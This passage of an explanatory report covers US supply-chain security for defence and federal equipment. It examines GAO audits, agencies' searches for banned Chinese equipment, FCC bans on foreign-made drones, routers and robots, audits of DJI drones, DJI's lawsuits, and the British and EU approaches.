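The third could settle a disagreement within the department. Some officials believe suppliers already have the information in their inventory software and could provide it cheaply. Other officials and industry representatives expect large extra costs, especially if the department adds the requirement after signing a contract. They suggest starting with critical parts and new weapons, which seems the best way to find out who is right.

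The department agreed with all three recommendations and expected to finish the work by June 2026. In early July 2026, GAO's web page for *Defense Industrial Base* still listed all of them as open.

### The search for banned Chinese equipment

A 2018 law generally prohibits federal agencies from buying telecommunications and video surveillance equipment made by certain companies linked to China, including their subsidiaries and affiliates. Camera makers are usually referring to this law when they call a product "NDAA-compliant". Agencies can keep equipment they bought before the ban.

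GAO's *Telecommunications* (May 2026) examined how six agencies had searched for such equipment. The Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury told GAO they had found none connected to their networks. The Defense Department found three instances, which it blocked from outside access until it could remove them. The Energy Department found a small amount and was dealing with the risks.

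The agencies used four search methods between them. Each agency used two or three, and none used all four.

| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search of hardware inventories | Banned brands in the agency's own records | Devices nobody recorded, or banned parts inside another brand's product |
| Network scan | Devices active on the network | Devices that are switched off or on networks the scan does not cover |
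| Search of purchase records | Orders that name a banned company | Equipment sold under another name or as part of a larger system |
| Physical search | Visible equipment, even if it is unplugged | Parts inside a closed case, or equipment at sites nobody visits |

GAO warned that network scans may leave out parts of an agency's network, including classified ones. The other gaps in the table follow from how the methods work. Using several methods helps because a camera missing from the inventory may still appear in a network scan. But all four methods could miss a banned chip inside a camera from a permitted brand.

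One agency official told GAO that manufacturers were reluctant to share details of their supply chains, so the agency could not determine whether its devices contained parts from banned companies. Other officials wanted a complete list of those companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, but acknowledged that it would be accurate only on the day it was compiled.

The results are fairly good evidence that these six agencies have few openly branded devices from the banned companies on the networks they searched, but they provide little information about tampering. An agency could pass even if it used many ZBT routers, because the law does not name ZBT.

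### Satellites, drones and AI

In November 2026, GAO reported on the supply chains for military satellites. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, three Space Force programmes had reported problems such as limited manufacturing capacity for critical parts. In April, the Air Force had announced a service to monitor supply-chain risks, but it had not put anyone in charge of it. GAO made three recommendations, mainly about leadership and cooperation, and the department agreed with them, but all three remain open. Carrying them out may make it easier to share a warning about a compromised part, but the audit was mostly about shortages and coordination.

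None of these supply-chain audits focused on drones or AI systems. GAO's three case studies in 2025 were the F-35, lithium batteries and artillery ammunition. The Reaper drone appeared only as an example of incomplete supply-chain mapping.

In a separate June 2023 audit, GAO reported that the Defense Department had no department-wide guidance on buying AI and recommended that it write some. GAO's October 2026 survey of ten Pentagon AI projects covered responsible use and monitoring. Both audits concern how the department manages AI, and GAO did not search for altered accelerators or model files in either.

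### No count of compromised devices

Twenty of the 23 civilian agencies had no procedures for detecting compromised products in 2020, so they were unlikely to report any. A lack of reported cases from these agencies is therefore very weak evidence that their equipment was clean.

GAO cites CISA's figure of about 180 supply-chain threats facing federal agencies, which is a count of the different threats that agencies might face, not of tampered devices found. GAO also reports that in fiscal year 2018 US authorities seized 213 shipments of network equipment with counterfeit trademarks, which is evidence of fraud but not of hidden functions in the equipment.

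An agency would have to inspect a random sample of its devices to estimate how many have been tampered with. If it examined 300 and found no tampering, it could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about 1 percent. In a department with 100,000 devices, almost 1,000 could still be compromised. If the inspection could detect only half of all tampering, the limit would rise to about 2 percent, or 2,000 devices. The inspection might be unable to detect a well-hidden trojan in a chip, and the agency would then learn nothing from the sample about how common such trojans were.

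In one example from the 2020 audit, GAO says an American software company found malware on 20 percent of the computers it tested, and that someone had installed it after the computers left the factory. The example appears to refer to a 2012 investigation by Microsoft, whose staff bought 20 computers in China and found malware on four. With a sample that small, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 6 to 44 percent. That rate would also apply only to the kinds of shops where Microsoft bought the computers, and federal agencies mostly buy theirs elsewhere.

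## Bans on foreign-made drones and robots

The 2018 law limits purchases by federal agencies, while the FCC's Covered List limits what anyone in the United States can buy. The list has applied to most new foreign-made drones since December 2025 and to most new foreign-made mobile robots since July 2026.

### How a product gets on the Covered List

Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before a company can import or sell them in the United States. A 2019 law turned this system into a security filter:

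1. Security agencies, or a group of agencies convened by the White House, determine that a product poses an unacceptable risk to national security or to Americans' safety.
2. The FCC adds the product to the Covered List.
3. New models of that product can no longer get authorisation, so nobody can legally import or sell them.

The FCC says it cannot list a product on its own initiative and must carry out the agencies' determinations, so the process does not include a second review of the evidence. It received the drone determination on 21 December 2025 and listed the drones the next day.

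The FCC's list had previously named particular companies, such as Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that drones were the first whole category the FCC listed by place of production. The FCC added three more such categories within eight months.

| Date listed | Product | What counts as foreign | Who can exempt a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2025 | Drones and their critical components | The determination does not define it | Pentagon or Homeland Security |
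| 23 March 2026 | Home routers | Any major stage abroad, including design | Pentagon or Homeland Security |
| 28 July 2026 | Power inverters with remote connections | Failing the "Buy American" test | Pentagon or Homeland Security |
| 28 July 2026 | Mobile robots | Failing the "Buy American" test | Pentagon only |

The listings apply to new models. Owners can keep their machines, and shops can still sell models the FCC authorised earlier. A router authorised before March 2026 can therefore stay on sale even if it contains a program like ENDLESSDOORS. The robot listing does not affect federal purchases, whereas a separate 2023 law stops federal agencies from buying Chinese drones. Holland & Knight (2025) point out that the FCC also gave itself a way to halt sales of older models in an October 2025 order.

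The official category for robots, "advanced robotic devices", is wider than its name suggests. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that it includes robot vacuums and lawn mowers that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), sense their surroundings and can connect to a network at 200 kilobits per second or faster. The category excludes fixed industrial arms, including the kind that worried officials at the F-35 factory.

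The speed threshold makes sense for a robot that might send video, but it is hardly relevant to remote control, since a command to stop or turn takes only a few bytes.

### The agencies' reasons and evidence

The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) reprints the drone determination in full. The agencies argue that some foreign governments can force a drone maker to hand over live images and locations, or to use an update to change how a drone behaves. They add that those governments might withhold updates, tamper with specific devices or "subtly degrade the performance" of drones and parts sold to Americans. Few official documents on drones mention this subtle degradation, which is the hardest of these risks to detect.

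The evidence for the bans is weaker than the reasoning. Much of it concerns smuggling drugs, attacking soldiers in Ukraine or threatening a crowd at the World Cup, all of which an American-made drone could also do. On data theft and remote control, the agencies cite CISA's guidance, which identified no known transfer of data to the Chinese government. They do not describe any examination of a drone's firmware or circuits.

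The agencies could cite real incidents involving robots, and K&L Gates lists three: the flaw that exposed thousands of robot vacuums in early 2026, the UniPwn attack on Unitree's robots, and the tunnel in an earlier Unitree robot dog. According to The Decoder, the agencies also objected that some countries forbid companies from telling customers about security flaws.

These incidents are good evidence that the robots were insecure, but not that a government had tampered with them. The first two were vulnerabilities, and the tunnel was an undisclosed service channel. A rule requiring basic security from every maker would have dealt with all three, whereas a ban based on country of origin would not address the same problems in an American robot.

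The ban may also make such flaws harder to find. Outside researchers discovered these flaws because the machines were cheap and easy to get, but new models will be expensive and hard to get in the United States. K&L Gates reports that the FCC has proposed cutting the number of foreign robots a company may import for research and development from 4,000 to 40.

### What counts as "foreign-produced"

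The FCC uses a test from the Buy American Act, a law on government purchasing, to decide whether robots and inverters count as domestic. According to Allen, Egan and colleagues in *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices*, a product passes only if it is manufactured in the United States and American components make up more than 65 percent of its total component cost. The law firm Steptoe says the threshold will be 75 percent from 2029.

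Suppose the parts of a robot dog cost $2,000, of which $1,200 is for American parts. That 60 percent share is too low, so the robot counts as foreign even if workers in Ohio assemble it. Morgan Lewis (2026) warns that an American company's robot can count as foreign for this reason. Vacuum Wars, a product-review site, describes a robot vacuum that may also count as foreign despite being assembled in California.

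If the maker switches to more expensive American motors and a stronger American frame, the American share of the cost rises to 70 percent. The robot then counts as domestic, although its main computer, radio and firmware may all still come from Shenzhen. This can happen because the test is based on the cost of parts, and the parts that give someone control of a robot are often among the cheapest.

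The router definition is far broader. The National Law Review notes that it seems to cover a router designed in an allied country, even if it is manufactured entirely in the United States. Covering design addresses the concern about firmware better, since designers write the code, but it would also cover a large share of the world's routers.

Under a newer rule, the FCC has generally refused since 13 October 2026 to authorise a device containing a "logic-bearing" component from a company on the Covered List, if that company could not get the finished device authorised itself. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that the FCC soon barred two products because they contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. Manufacturers have no central list of the companies whose parts trigger the rule, so to comply they need to know who their suppliers' suppliers are, which the Pentagon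 has struggled to find out. The FCC has also proposed requiring hardware and software bills of materials.

### The routes to exemption

Drones on the Pentagon's Blue UAS list are exempt until 1 January 2028. The Pentagon started the programme in 2020 to give its units small drones it had already vetted. Reviewers check each drone for banned Chinese parts and test its cybersecurity before listing it. The original ban on parts covered flight controllers, radios, cameras and software, but not motors or batteries. Drones that pass the Buy American test are exempt until the same date, and the FCC has also exempted toy drones.

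Other makers can apply for a "conditional approval". According to Allen and colleagues, applicants must disclose information including their owners, a detailed bill of materials, their firmware's country of origin and who controls software updates. They must also submit a plan, with dates, for moving production to the United States.

The information about updates and firmware would help a security reviewer, but the production plan has little to do with whether a robot is safe today. The listed disclosures do not include an independent analysis of the firmware, although officials can ask for more. K&L Gates read the process as a way to secure manufacturing commitments more than a technical security audit.

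By late November 2026, 71 companies had received approvals across the listed categories, and the average review time had fallen from 40 days to 24. Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026) cites the FCC for these figures and for the $4.4 billion in investment and 4,700 American jobs that the companies had promised. The FCC approved the first robots, four lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna, on 9 September (Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots*).

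### How a ban can stop security patches

The FCC nearly made drones already in use less safe. Companies can normally make small changes to an authorised device, including firmware updates, without applying again. In October 2025 the FCC withdrew this permission for equipment on its Covered List, which then consisted of named companies and their products. When it added every foreign drone to the list two months later, the rule would have stopped makers from patching drones that Americans already owned.

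The FCC responded with temporary waivers, the first of which, in January 2026, allowed updates for drones until January 2027. In May the agency extended the waiver for drones and routers to at least 1 January 2029 and widened it to cover larger software changes, according to the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026). The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) gave robots and inverters the same waiver on the day they were added to the list. DroneDJ's *DJI, Autel drones cleared for firmware updates until 2029* (2026) reports that operators were relieved, as many had feared that their working drones would be left without support.

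Consumer Reports warns that updates might stop after the waivers' deadline, which falls within the working life of a robot bought today. FCC staff have said they will recommend a permanent rule. Even with the waivers, hardware changes still require special permission, so a maker whose supplier stops producing a chip may have to stop producing the robot. The FCC granted its first such permission for a robot in the autumn of 2026.

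The larger problem is that the waiver still allows software updates, which the agencies named as a way for a foreign government to disable American drones. Makers generally don't have to file the smaller updates with the FCC, so nobody there checks them. For drones already in American hands, the government has made the same choice that CISA's advice forces on owners, and has decided that known flaws are a more urgent danger than a malicious update. That is probably right, but it means the ban doesn't protect existing drones from one.

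### Whether origin is a good guide to risk

The case for judging drones and robots by origin starts with the limits of inspection. A buyer can't rule out a trojan in a chip, and firmware that passes every test can change later. Regulators also couldn't examine every model in depth, even if the makers cooperated. It is therefore reasonable to ask who made the product and who can give that maker orders. A Chinese company would find it hard to refuse a secret order from its government, and an American court could do little about it afterwards.

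The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the robot ban, argues that the United States acted before foreign robots became as embedded as foreign telecoms equipment did. Replacing equipment after it has spread is slow and expensive. Semafor's *US bans import of new Chinese robots* (2026) reports that Americans use Chinese humanoids and robot dogs almost entirely for research and entertainment, so a ban costs less now than it would in ten years.

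Origin is still only a rough guide to whether a drone is compromised. Nobody knows the real rates, but suppose for illustration that one foreign drone model in 1,000 has a hidden function, compared with one American model in 10,000. Replacing 1,000 foreign models with American ones would then cut the expected number of compromised models from one to 0.1, but about 999 of the banned models would be clean. An army might gladly accept that trade-off, though a farmer who uses drones to spray crops probably wouldn't.

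The argument that governments can compel manufacturers also applies to some countries much more than others. The agencies wrote of "certain foreign countries", but until the Pentagon clears a Swedish mower, the listings treat it the same as a Chinese one. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes the ban as formally neutral between countries but widely understood to be aimed at China.

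A worldwide ban makes more sense as industrial policy. The agencies said they wanted a domestic drone industry able to meet wartime demand, and the Foundation for American Innovation acknowledges that the robot listing protects American manufacturers from competition. Semafor reports that those manufacturers had lobbied for months for action against Chinese robots. China accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security to suppress Chinese companies, according to RTHK's *China hits back at US import ban on humanoid robots* (2026). Domestic manufacturing is a legitimate answer to dependence on foreign suppliers, but wanting it shouldn't count as evidence that foreign hardware has been tampered with.

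Drones from American companies can still depend on Chinese parts. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which had relied on a Chinese supplier for its batteries. Skydio had to limit customers to one battery per drone for several months. American code can also have serious flaws, such as the login bypass in AMI's server controllers.

### What audits of DJI drones found

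DJI is the best test of the argument because people have examined its drones for years. Auditors have repeatedly found weaknesses but no secret transmission of data to China.

In 2018 Kivu, a consultancy hired by DJI, concluded that users could control what data their drones collected and sent. The US Interior Department tested a government version of DJI's drones in 2019 and found no data leaving the system. In 2020 Booz Allen Hamilton, working for the drone-services firm PrecisionHawk, examined three government-oriented DJI models and found no evidence that they sent data to DJI or China. A 2021 Pentagon report found no malicious code in two government models, but the Pentagon soon said that the report's release had been unauthorised and that DJI drones remained a potential threat.

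Researchers with no tie to DJI or its customers reported less favourable results. In 2020 the French security firm Synacktiv found that DJI's Android app could download and install new code without going through Google's app store. DJI said the feature was meant to replace hacked copies of the app, but it let the company change software on a customer's phone without Google being able to check it. In 2023 researchers from Ruhr University Bochum and the CISPA research centre reported 16 vulnerabilities in DJI drones, some of which could crash a drone in flight. DJI fixed them before publication.

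This record is evidence against the claim that DJI's drones routinely spy on their owners. It is much weaker evidence against sabotage, because the auditors mostly looked at data leaving the drone, which would not reveal a trigger that had not yet fired. Another limitation is that several audits covered special government versions of the drones.

A law Congress passed in December 2024 gave security agencies a year to assess equipment from DJI and Autel, another Chinese drone maker, and required the FCC to list the equipment if they did not. The formal review never happened, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI sues the FCC over its prohibition on importing new foreign-made drones*. That was a missed opportunity, because a public audit might have found a specific problem, even though it would not have proved the drones secure. Without one, DJI can say that nobody has ever identified a threat.

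### Cost and reliability of the replacements

Most of the evidence on replacements comes from users with an interest in keeping their drones, but the findings are consistent. In 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that, according to an internal Interior Department memo, the first Blue UAS drones cost eight to 14 times as much as the drones the department had been buying. The memo also included an estimate that relying on them would cut the department's sensor capabilities by 95 percent. The Blue UAS list has grown a great deal since then, so those figures describe the worst stage of the transition.

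Florida tried its own ban in 2023. A police sergeant from Orlando told state senators that his force had seen five failures among approved drones in about 18 months, and none among its DJI drones in five years. This is a small sample from one force, and he did not give the flying hours needed for a fair comparison. *DJI wins key procedural victory in lawsuit over inclusion on Pentagon backlist* (Fan, 2026) repeats a *Wall Street Journal* report in which police said that American drones cost three to five times as much and performed worse. Fan writes for the state-run Global Times, which has a motive to choose that passage.

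Chinese humanoid robots also sell for much less than Western ones and ship in much larger numbers. The Polish newspaper report *USA boją się chińskich robotów. Zapadła przełomowa decyzja* (Rzeczpospolita) gives typical prices of under $20,000 for Chinese models and $50,000 to $100,000 for Western ones. It also cites Counterpoint Research figures showing that Unitree and AgiBot each shipped more than 5,000 humanoids in a year, while Tesla, Figure AI and Agility together shipped about 450. The robots differ in strength and skill, so their prices are not directly comparable.

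Higher drone costs can affect safety, because a fire service that can afford only one drone where it used to have four may have to send a firefighter into a building in place of a drone. Supporters of the bans expect prices to fall as American production grows. This is plausible but could take years, since DJI built its lead over more than a decade.

### DJI's court cases

DJI is fighting two legal battles, and neither is likely to establish whether its drones are safe.

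The first case is against the FCC. DJI asked the agency to reconsider the drone listing in January 2026, then petitioned the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit on 20 February. Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Drone Company Sues FCC Over Blacklisting* (2026) summarises DJI's claims that the FCC skipped required procedures, exceeded the powers Congress had given it, and denied DJI a chance to answer the accusations. The FCC replies that the law left it no choice. If the court accepts that argument, DJI will lose without the FCC having had to weigh the evidence. The case was still pending in August 2026.

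The second concerns the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies", which bars the Defense Department from contracting with the companies on it. On 14 August the appeals court in Washington, D.C. ordered a lower court to reconsider whether DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The Pentagon had blacked out its whole explanation in the public version of its report, and the judge had ruled without reading the secret version. The appeals court wrote that there was "no publicly stated rationale" for the Pentagon's belief, as quoted in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026).

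The ruling was at best a partial win for DJI, which called it a significant step. The Tom's Hardware article *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban* reports that the court rejected the company's other arguments and left it on the list, and that the Pentagon had issued a new listing in June on different grounds. Even a complete victory would leave the FCC ban in place.

### Humanoid robots in the 2027 defence bill

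The robot listing does not restrict federal purchases, so Congress is addressing those separately. On 22 July 2026, the House of Representatives passed its version of the 2027 defence bill, which includes a clause called the GUARD Act. According to Cleary Gottlieb, the clause would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoid robots made by foreign adversaries, including China. Rzeczpospolita reports that it would also ban leasing and using them.

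The clause was not yet law in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House bill with the Senate armed services committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The House and Senate have to agree on one text before the president can sign it.

A ban on humanoids would seem to leave out four-legged robots such as the Go2, which armies are more likely to use soon. A separate Senate proposal from Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer is broader. It would bar all federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots from adversary countries, but let the military and police study them if the robots cannot exchange data with China, according to Global Times' *Proposal by some US lawmakers to ban govt use of Chinese humanoid*. That exception is sensible because researchers need to keep taking these robots apart to examine them.

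### Britain and the European Union

Neither Britain nor the EU has banned foreign-made drones or robots from general sale. Both rely more on security rules that apply to every maker and on limits on suppliers in sensitive places.

Since April 2024, Britain has barred makers of consumer connected products from using universal default passwords and required them to state how long they will provide security updates. In 2022, ministers told departments to stop installing, at sensitive government sites, cameras from companies subject to China's intelligence law. A newer procurement law lets ministers exclude a supplier from public contracts on security grounds. These powers depend on knowing who the supplier is, and not knowing this was part of the problem with the cameras on the K3 Scout boats.

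The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products to fix vulnerabilities throughout a stated support period, normally at least five years. Chinese robot makers will therefore have to issue patches that US rules allow only under a temporary waiver. In January 2026 the European Commission also proposed powers to restrict high-risk suppliers in critical sectors. Drones were among the products it had in mind, so the EU may move closer to the American approach.

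Lithuania has a narrower rule. Since 2025 it has barred companies from countries it considers hostile, including China, from remotely controlling larger solar, wind and battery installations. Owners can keep Chinese inverters if they cut off that access. The rule addresses the risk of someone abroad switching equipment off, and it costs far less than replacing the equipment. It would not stop a hidden function that works without a connection.
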